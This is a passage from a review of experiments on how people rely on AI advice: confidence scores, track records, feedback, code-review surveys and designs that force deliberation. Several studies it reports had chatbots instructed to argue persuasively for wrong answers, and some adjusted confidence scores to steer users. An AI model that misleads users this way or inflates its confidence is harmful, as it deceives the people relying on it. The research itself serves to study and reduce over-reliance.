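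Fregosi and colleagues compared one AI's helpful labels with its misleading ones. They describe this as a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated scores, but calibration is a property of many outputs together, and even a well-calibrated AI should be wrong on one in ten of the outputs it marks 90%. Participants followed the labels, but no group worked without them, so the experiment can't show whether the labels helped overall. Everyone also saw the same labels on the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for some of the results.

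Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the scores between groups instead. Their 126 participants identified American cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%. Advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points with the 70% scores, compared with 6.5 points when the scores were too low and 7.2 when they were too high. Participants received no feedback, and only about a quarter of those with misleading scores noticed which way the scores were wrong.

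In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new people whether the AI was over-confident, under-confident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with misleading scores now recognised the problem, but accuracy did not improve significantly. With the over-confident AI, people accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often.

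The notice may have contributed to this. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10 points. Participants knew which way to correct the scores but not by how much.

### Learning what the scores mean

With more practice, people can work out the correction themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, so always giving the same judgement would have scored about 50%.

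Each person did 50 trials in one of four conditions.

| Scores | Best rule for judging the AI right | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | Score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Over-confident | Score above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Under-confident | Score above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for over-confident and under-confident scores so well that they ended up as accurate as the standard group. In the reversed condition, where a high score meant that the AI was probably wrong, people began below chance because they assumed it meant the AI was probably right. They improved by about as many points as the others, but 44% of them were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

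Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how people learned. It assumes that a person converts the AI's score, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that the AI is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, whatever its score, and w is their sensitivity to the score. If w is zero, they ignore the score, and if it is negative, they read it backwards. After each trial, the person compares v with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust both quantities in proportion to the surprise:

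new b = b + α × (g − v), and

new w = w + α′ × (g − v) × ln(c / (1 − c)).

The learning rates α and α′ set the size of the adjustments, and each can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

For example, the average person started with b at about 0.6 and w at about 0.7, so they took a score of 90% to mean an 89% chance of being right. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, the learning rates fitted to the over-confident condition (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w after an error) lower b to 0.19 and w to about 0.6. The person will then take the next score of 90% to mean about an 82% chance.

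By the end, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 in the over-confident condition and risen to 2.5 in the under-confident one. People in the over-confident condition therefore treated a score of 50% as about a 13% chance that the AI was right, while those in the under-confident condition treated it as about a 92% chance. People also became much more sensitive to the scores. Baseline trust changed more after the AI's errors than after its successes in the over-confident condition, and more after its successes in the under-confident one.

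In the reversed condition, people who learned the pattern ended with a clearly negative w. The rest ended with a w of about zero, so they had stopped using the score but had not learned to invert it. In the model, this is because they adjusted w more slowly, about 30 times more slowly after an AI error. But Li and Steyvers grouped people by their final performance, so the difference in fitted learning rates partly restates the result.

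In this experiment, participants learned how to read a statistic from cases. But the conditions for learning were unusually good, because participants saw the correct answer every time and about 25 of the 50 outputs were wrong. An AI with a 2% error rate would produce that many errors only after about 1,250 outputs.

The scores were also unusually informative, since someone who used the best rule would have been right 97% of the time. Even the standard scores were not calibrated in the usual sense. Outputs marked 60% were right about 96% of the time, judging from how the researchers generated the scores. So all four groups had to learn what the scores meant.

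### Confidence alongside accuracy

Reviewers may see a confidence score together with an overall accuracy figure. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested this combination on 1,224 people, using the speed-dating task from the experiments on stated accuracy. Participants read that a model was 60% or 90% accurate. Its confidence scores were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%. After making 20 predictions, participants learned that the model had been right in 55% or 95% of those cases, then made 20 more.

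High confidence scores made people think each prediction was more likely to be right, by about 7 points in the first half for the models that scored 55%. But they had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model. Stated accuracy had a smaller effect on belief but a more consistent effect on behaviour.

Observed accuracy had the largest effect on switching once people knew it. In the second half, people who had seen the model score 95% switched to its answer more often than those who had seen 55%, by 0.75 standard deviations. The difference between high and low stated accuracy was 0.19 standard deviations, and confidence had no detectable effect. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suspect that the effect on belief was partly anchoring, because people reported their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the score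 they had just seen.

Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment tested whether people follow a generally confident model more than a generally unconfident one. It didn't test whether people use scores to distinguish between outputs of the same model, which is the main use of a score. For three of the four models, the scores were only weakly related to whether the predictions were right, so it was reasonable to give them little weight.

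Evidence is mixed on whether confidence scores help people choose which of an AI's outputs to follow. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people followed an AI more when its score was above 80% and less when it was below 60%. According to Nizri and colleagues, showing the scores in that experiment was not enough to improve the decisions people made with the AI, which also depended on whether people knew things that could make up for its errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

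### Scores adjusted on purpose

If people misread accurate scores, a developer could change the scores to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. The researchers trained a model on data from people who had received this advice to predict whether someone would change their answer and by how much. They then searched for the score adjustment that gave the best predicted final answers.

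The adjustment never changed which answer the AI recommended, but it made the AI look more confident, especially when it was close to undecided. In new experiments with 50 Americans per task, half of whom saw the adjusted scores, accuracy rose on nearly all tasks. With British participants, the adjusted scores raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

People probably benefited because they accepted more advice and the advice was better than their own judgement. The advice was right about 80% to 90% of the time, while earlier participants working alone were right on 64% to 73% of questions. In simulations, the adjustment added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. This may explain why inflated scores reduced the benefit of advice in the city experiment by Li and colleagues, where the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone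 65%.

Nizri and colleagues adjusted scores to offset a different habit. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so if they react to 90% as if it were 80%, the system displays 90% when the true figure is 80%. In experiments on rain forecasts and loans, ordinary calibration made little difference to how closely people's decisions followed the scores, but adding this adjustment made the decisions follow them more closely. This shows greater reliance on the scores, but it doesn't show that the decisions were better.

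The best adjustment also depends on its purpose. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were a type associated with cancer, practised with a 94%-accurate AI, and then worked without it. Only those who had seen overly cautious AI scores became better calibrated. They had been too sure of their answers, and they became less extreme in all their estimates without learning which cells to be less sure about. Inflated scores might therefore improve the decisions people make with an AI, while overly cautious ones make people better at judging their own uncertainty.

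The main objection is that an adjusted score misleads the reviewer. A doctor who reads an adjusted "90%" may rely on that false figure to decide whether to order another test or what to tell a patient. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and say the method is not suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues add that a company could use the same technique to push people into choices that harm them.

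An adjustment could also stop working if reviewers get feedback on individual questions. Vodrahalli's participants got none, but the dot experiment suggests that reviewers can learn from feedback to discount inflated scores. An adjustment fitted to the average person could make someone who already takes scores at face value rely too much on the AI.

In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) propose a more honest way to make scores easier to use, which is to align them with the reviewer's own confidence. They point out that even calibrated scores can mislead a rational reviewer, because the reviewer may know things about a case that the AI doesn't. With aligned scores, if both the AI and the reviewer consider a disease more likely in one group of patients than in another, the disease should be at least as common in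 the first group.

When this holds, a reviewer needs only one cut-off on the AI's score for each level of their own confidence. A reviewer with four levels of confidence, using an AI with eleven possible scores, would learn four cut-offs instead of the right decision for each of 44 combinations. The argument is mathematical, and the tests ran a learning algorithm on data from earlier experiments, so it is still uncertain how much faster people would learn.

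A developer could also keep the accurate score on the screen and show any adjusted signal separately, with a clear statement of its purpose, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends. These experiments did not test whether an adjustment still works when reviewers know about it.

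## Chatbot advisers with a good or bad track record, with and without feedback

The people who learned to read an AI's confidence scores saw the correct answer after every trial, but reviewers at work may learn it months later or never. Besides giving a verdict and a score, a chatbot can also argue for its answer and reply to objections. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people can learn how much to trust such an adviser, and whether they need feedback to do so.

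### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 American students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, logic and probability. One was about which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates forward. The students got 49% right, no better than guessing, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The students knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. The average conversation lasted just over a minute.

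The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, two or none, depending on the group. Each student had been confident about all four questions but had got two wrong. After each conversation, the student answered again and then learned the correct answer.

The fifth conversation was the test. It covered a question the student had been unsure about, and the adviser always argued against the student's first answer. In every group, the adviser was right about half the time in this conversation.

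The main measure is the share of students who chose the adviser's answer after the last conversation. Some would have switched anyway, because they had only guessed the first time. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

(1 − c)/2,

where c is the student's first confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A student who was purely guessing (c = 0) would switch half the time, and a student who was certain (c = 1) would never switch. Average confidence in the last question was 21%, which gives a chance baseline of about 40%. The formula is an assumption about how people use the confidence scale, since no group answered twice without advice. Comparisons between the groups don't depend on it.

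### When students were unsure of their answer

A second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 other students, who never learned the correct answers. The table shows how many students the adviser persuaded in the last conversation.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
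| Never right | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students followed the adviser that had always been right much more than the one that had always been wrong. The 80% for the adviser with a mixed record did not differ reliably from either of the other figures. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference. Success rates near 90% left little room for a difference to show, but students' confidence also moved towards the adviser's answer by about the same amount in all three groups (46, 43 and 45 points).

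Even after learning that the adviser had been wrong four times out of four, 61% of students followed it, well above the 40% baseline. Someone with no prior view of the adviser would estimate the chance that its next answer was right at (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or one in six, and would keep their own answer. But many students had probably used chatbots before. If that experience was equivalent to seeing ten earlier answers, eight of them right, four errors would lower their estimate only to 8/14, or 57%, making the choice between the adviser's answer and their own a closer one.

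Students' initial trust in the adviser seems to have been high. In the first conversations of these two experiments, before the adviser had any record, students who disagreed with it had been confident in their own answers. It still persuaded 84% of them when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

The last conversation did not make the students with feedback more accurate. They answered 51% of its questions correctly before it and 47% after. When the adviser was right, 76% of students switched to its answer (their RAIR), but when it was wrong, only 18% kept their own right answer (their RSR). The two rates add up to 94%, compared with about 100% if students had switched at random. Students whose adviser had always been right had learned its record correctly, but the record made them easier to mislead. Among those who received misleading advice in the last conversation, 96% accepted the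 wrong answer.

### When students were sure and right

The first two experiments ran at different times, so their students may have differed in other ways. The third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It also replaced the conversation, for about half of them, with a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons.

The last question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was over-reliance. The chance baseline was about 3%.

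| | Adviser always right before | Adviser never right before |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students were much harder to persuade when they were sure, but feedback mattered as it had before. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive than the one that had always been right, a difference that chance could easily explain. A rough 95% interval runs from 30 points in favour of the bad record to 10 points in favour of the good one. This leaves room for a small benefit from a good record, but not one close to the 46 points seen with feedback.

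Students with and without feedback had discussed four cases with the same kind of adviser, but a case taught them about the adviser only if they found out whether it had been right. In the Berlin experiments, too, the trainees who became more watchful had found out that the aid missed faults. A reviewer who has handled hundreds of AI outputs without learning which were wrong may know little more about the AI's reliability than a newcomer.

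Jones and colleagues stress that the figure for a conversation with a discredited adviser, 21%, was not significantly above the baseline. But it is seven times the baseline and the group was small, so it would be risky to conclude that four known failures made these students immune.

The students might have built up personal trust in an adviser that chatted with them, or simply learned that its answers were a good or bad sign. Comparing conversation with hints helps to separate these explanations. A good record multiplied the odds of success by about eight in conversation and about five for hints, but the difference between these effects was not significant. This fits the simpler explanation, that students learned how good a sign the answers were, though the record affected their confidence ratings slightly more in conversation (p = .049). Overall, conversation won over 42% of students, compared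 with 17% for hints.

### Noticing an error without being told

Students without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when these students disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But resisting its wrong answers did not make them more sceptical in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

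This resistance depended on how confident people already were. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a right answer was about 1 point more persuasive than a wrong one for people who had been 50% confident, and 17 points more persuasive for those who had been 90% confident. With bare hints, right answers had no advantage even when students were confident, apparently because students needed to hear the argument to find something wrong with it.

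Two earlier studies found that people can learn how good an adviser is without feedback. In one, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people guessed the dates of historical events, and an adviser who put the US constitution in 1450 would have given himself away. In the other, by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement can stand in for feedback if people are usually right. Suppose a reviewer is right on a share h of two-answer questions and an AI on a share a, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on a share

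ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

of the questions. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 95%-accurate AI on 86% of questions and with a 60%-accurate AI on only 58%. That difference is large enough to notice. A reviewer who is right half the time will agree with every AI on 50% of questions, however good it is.

Jones and colleagues deliberately made their students' own answers no guide to an adviser's accuracy. Each student had been wrong on two of the first four questions, and every adviser agreed with them on two. The experiments therefore show that people can't judge an AI without feedback in that situation. An expert who checks routine work may do better. But people's confidence is a poor sign of whether their own answers are a good guide, at least on hard questions like these. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

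### The same track record from a person

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. The researchers recruited American adults online, and 263 of them made the final decisions. Some of these 263 talked to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and others to a fellow participant whom the researchers had told which answer to argue for. Everyone got feedback. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and about half the time in the last. Participants were about 90% confident in their first answer to the last question, so these results belong with the high-confidence ones.

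| | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time before |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

A good track record helped the AI but made no reliable difference for the human advisers. People also started out more willing to follow the AI. In first conversations where the adviser and participant disagreed, the AI persuaded 83% of participants, while the human advisers persuaded 50%.

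These human advisers didn't represent expert colleagues well, because the researchers had assigned them positions that they often didn't understand. Even when arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Jones and colleagues suggest that bad explanations cancelled out the benefit of a good record. Participants' beliefs about the adviser's identity seem to have mattered less. About half of those with a human adviser thought the adviser was an AI, and they were no easier or harder to persuade than the rest.

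People were now somewhat able to tell good advice from bad. With the AI, they switched to a right answer 78% of the time and kept a right answer 37% of the time, a total of 115%. With human advisers, the figures were 65% and 67%, a total of 132%. The AI's greater persuasiveness may have made its wrong answers harder to resist, but the difference between the two kinds of adviser could be due to chance (p = .27).

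Feedback seems to raise trust in a good adviser as well as lower it in a bad one, although Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their planned comparison, the AI's success at persuading people rose only from 83% in the first conversation to 90% after a perfect record, which was not significant. But the 83% was too high, because the adviser in that comparison was right more often in the first conversation than in the last. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added later, gives a rise from 74% to 90% (p = .041). In the third experiment, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students who knew about the record and 38% of those who didn't. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, by contrast, watching a model's forecasts miss put people off using it even when it forecast better than they did.

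### Mistaken or misleading

After the conversations, participants rated from one to seven how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. In the first experiment, students whose adviser had never been right in the first four conversations rated both as likely, giving 5.7 to honest error and 5.9 to deliberate misleading. The two ratings were also nearly equal in the other two groups, so students did not distinguish between the two explanations.

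Getting all four two-answer questions wrong was a clue that the adviser was trying to mislead. An honest adviser that guessed would do so only one time in 16, and one that was usually right would do so far less often. However, the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people, and a student could reasonably suppose that they mislead AIs too. Whether the adviser was honest matters because honest errors may be limited to one kind of question, while an adviser that is trying to mislead can give a bad answer on any subject, with a convincing explanation.

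Participants' ratings sometimes reflected an adviser's record when their behaviour did not. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, students said that the adviser with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the others (3.0 against 4.0), yet all three advisers were equally persuasive. In the first experiment, students who got feedback rated the reliability of the adviser that was never right at 2.5 out of seven, but 61% of them still followed it. Without feedback, however, students mistakenly thought the adviser that had always been wrong was less likely to have made errors than the one that had been right half the time.

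An organisation that surveys its reviewers might therefore find that they know an AI is unreliable even though they keep accepting its outputs. The stakes were also low for most of the students, who earned nothing for accuracy and held all five conversations in one session. The fourth experiment had no group without feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without it comes only from students. An ordinary chatbot may also warn its users by hedging when it is unsure, but because of the advisers' instructions, these students rarely got such a warning.

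### What code reviewers say they need

Professional programmers report starting out much more suspicious. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who review pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). When asked how much they initially trust the code to be correct, 64.9% rated AI-written changes lower than human-written ones, 24.3% rated them the same, and 10.9% rated them higher.

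The students compared a fluent argument with their own shaky answer, while the programmers compared AI-written code with the work of human colleagues, whose records they may know. Programmers who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported, if anything, a slightly smaller gap in trust. This counts against the idea that they lost trust through feedback, as failed tests and bug reports exposed the AI's errors. It doesn't rule that out, though, because people who already trusted AI may have chosen to review more of its code.

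The survey also covered the evidence that reviewers want before they approve a change.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most often approve after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Most often approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block a change if a doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
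| Would pause if it was unclear who was responsible | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Want a summary of what AI wrote and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Want a statement from someone who can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect tests on an AI-written change (65.0% against 52.1%), but less willing to base their approval on those tests. These answers are compatible because an AI that misunderstands a task can write a test containing the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass. Reviewers also complained that AI-written code can look right but contain subtle errors, and that it is often written without regard for the rest of the project.

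Track records mattered less for AI than for people. When judging a human-written change, 77.9% of reviewers considered the author's record. For an AI-written change, 32.3% considered the tool's reputation, and 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted it. These reviewers mostly wanted evidence about the specific change and a person who could answer for it, and an average error rate provides neither.

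*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, found a similar reluctance. For all eight kinds of change it asked about, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when automated checks had passed. The gap was largest for changes that reorganise code without altering what it does. Both surveys always asked about human-written code first, which may have encouraged people to contrast the two. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* therefore treats its differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

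### What reviewers do with an AI label

The students' ratings did not always match their choices, so what people say in a survey may not reflect what they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated and varied which sections had the label. Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for a complex 25-line section. Many said they had read it more thoroughly, but their eye movements, which are shorter in line-by-line reading, did not change in length.

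This is weaker evidence of a gap between words and behaviour than it may seem. A reviewer who spends longer on each line may well be thinking harder about it, but the label came with highlighting and the prompt text, which could have drawn reviewers' attention whatever they thought of AI. Khojah and colleagues did not assess whether reviewers found more of the planted faults, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

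In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision labelled as written by either a person or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The task involved a single small revision, so it doesn't show how reviewers treat a whole pull request, where they may also care about who will maintain the code.

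## Intuitive and deliberative judgement in checking AI advice

Many proposals for reducing over-reliance assume that reviewers accept wrong outputs because they judge too quickly, and that they will catch more errors if a system makes them stop and think. On this assumption, the extra time programmers spent on code labelled as AI-written should have helped them find faults. The idea comes from a theory that people have two kinds of thinking, intuitive and deliberative.

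### The theory and its critics

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the theory famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Kahneman and Klein summarise it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). "System 1" operations are automatic, involuntary and almost effortless, like recognising from a friend's voice on the phone that they are tired. "System 2" operations are voluntary and effortful, like multiplying 17 by 24. System 2 can also check what System 1 suggests, but people often don't make the effort.

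In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked how much the ball costs, most people immediately think of 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, and adding up the two prices shows that 10 cents is wrong. But about half the students at top American universities give the intuitive answer, and at somewhat less selective ones the share reaches 90%.

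Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes. In their account, Type 1 processes quickly produce a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes. They reply to five common criticisms, including that the features listed for each type, such as fast, unconscious and error-prone, don't reliably occur together. They agree that this counts against some theories, but they define Type 2 thinking more narrowly, as thinking that depends on working memory and allows people to reason about hypothetical situations. It is usually slower, but they don't define it by its speed.

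*Only One?* (2013), a commentary on the article, disputes this defence, arguing that the model Evans and Stanovich end up with looks much like a single-process theory. Researchers can test whether more effort improves decisions about AI without settling that dispute. But the narrower definition is a useful warning against treating a reviewer's speed as proof of whether they reasoned or answered correctly.

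### Statistics can be intuitive and cases deliberative

Error statistics may seem to require deliberation from reviewers, while worked cases inform their intuition. Base-rate neglect appears to fit this division. A description of Jack, who likes puzzles, brings an engineer to mind at once, but combining that description with "30 engineers in 100" takes arithmetic.

Experiments by the psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues count against the first half of this. In 2008, De Neys and Tamara Glumicic reported that people took longer to answer when a description and a base rate pointed to different professions, even if they went with the description. They also remembered those base rates better, although they had rarely mentioned them when thinking aloud. In later experiments, Bence Bago and De Neys had people answer against a deadline while memorising a pattern of dots, which left little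 capacity for deliberation, and then answer again without the deadline or the memory task. Most people whose final answer was the one the base rate favoured had already given it the first time.

People can sense quickly that a base rate conflicts with their impression. The experiments that showed this used extreme base rates, such as 995 people out of 1,000, and printed them next to the description. A reviewer who read an AI's false discovery rate in training last week may not sense a conflict.

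Someone who remembers that an AI is "95% accurate" can also fall into the habit of accepting everything it produces without checking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people generally do something similar. They form an overall impression of the AI's competence and act on that instead of evaluating each recommendation and its explanation.

Reviewers can use worked cases for slow comparison. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) had 69 physicians diagnose 12 chest X-rays each, choosing from 14 options. For some X-rays, the participants saw an AI's diagnosis and, for comparison, four other images in which physicians had confirmed the same condition.

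| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and a map of the regions that influenced it | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

(The figures are the physicians' accuracy.)

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples worked best. However, each figure has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so the 5-point lead over the bare diagnosis could easily be chance. The examples did not help physicians catch the AI's mistakes. One reason may be that all four showed the condition the AI had named, so physicians could use them to judge how well the X-ray fitted that diagnosis, but not whether it fitted another one better. Examples of the most likely alternative might be more useful, though Solomon and colleagues didn't test them.

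### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were very good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept the economist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. For example, nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how, but interviews about particular incidents revealed the signs they had been using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

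According to Kahneman and Klein, this kind of intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition because the events are too complex to predict. Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed remarkably good at telling which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

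A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is skilled, because a lucky guess and real recognition feel the same. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking instead at the environment and the person's history of learning.

Whether reviewers of AI outputs can trust an intuition depends on what the intuition is about. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans and learned the outcomes of many of them may have a well-founded feeling that a shadow the AI has marked is harmless. A feeling that "the AI tends to get this sort of thing wrong" draws on a separate skill. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of one's tasks but not others, and they think this is usual.

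Intuitions about an AI's errors often fail both conditions. Some AIs err in regular ways, but others vary from one use to the next. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that a diagnostic system built on GPT-4 could suggest different diagnoses to different clinicians who had given it the same case. Feedback is often slow, as earlier sections described, and can be one-sided. A programmer who rejects an AI's code and writes a replacement never finds out whether the original would have worked, so unjustified distrust can go uncorrected for years.

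Model updates make the problem worse. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 outputs on each of 60 working days before the developer replaces the model, and 2% of the outputs are wrong. The reviewer sees 1,200 outputs but only 24 errors, probably of several kinds. A reviewer who found out whether each output was right might learn to recognise one common kind of error, since some skills take little practice. (Kahneman and Klein point out that a child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats.) But 24 examples are too few to develop an intuition for the rarer kinds, and the new model may not make the same mistakes.

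The radiologist's knowledge of scans is still good after the update, but their sense of the AI's weak spots may not be, and they can't tell this from how the intuition feels. Kahneman and Klein say that people must keep monitoring an algorithm's performance and any relevant changes in its environment, and warn that people grow less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. An organisation at least knows when it installs a new model, so it can tell reviewers to treat their old impressions as out of date and give them a new set of checked outputs to learn from.

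### Deciding first, waiting or asking

If reviewers' intuition about the AI is unreliable, a designer can try to make them deliberate. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. They showed photographs of meals to 199 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions with an explanation, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

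In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once, in one case with a message about the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three slower designs worked as follows:

- Participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

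| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Slower designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The slower designs cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people using them still did far worse on these meals than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first is better than waiting or asking.

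Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and people became much more accurate on those, but the averages imply that their accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to about 67%. Because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, this small loss cancelled most of the large gain. People still got better at choosing which suggestions to accept, since they became more sceptical of wrong ones than of right ones. The slower designs would be more worthwhile where missing an AI's error does much more harm than rejecting a correct output.

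Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but their comparison between designs only partly supports this. On five-point scales, participants rated the slower designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), though they found the task no harder. They also gave these designs slightly lower marks for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but these differences were not significant. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. This correlation could simply mean that trusting people accept more bad advice, whatever the design.

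The experiment also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the slower designs mostly helped people who scored high on this, and so might widen the gap between them and others. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, with high scorers going from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. The groups differed more on getting both the ingredient and its replacement right, where high scorers went from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to 6%. Only the high scorers' gain on this measure was significant, but the published analysis did not test whether it was reliably larger than the low scorers' gain. High scorers disliked the slower designs, while low scorers rated them about the same as the other designs.

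A gentler approach is to give people only part of the explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance in two experiments, one with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. All such measures work against people's strong preference for avoiding mental effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a review of more than 100 studies, by Louise David and colleagues, which found this preference across a wide range of tasks.

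### Adopting the AI's answer

The meal experiment used a simulated adviser, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, had people solve puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem with access to a real chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Participants could choose whether to consult it.

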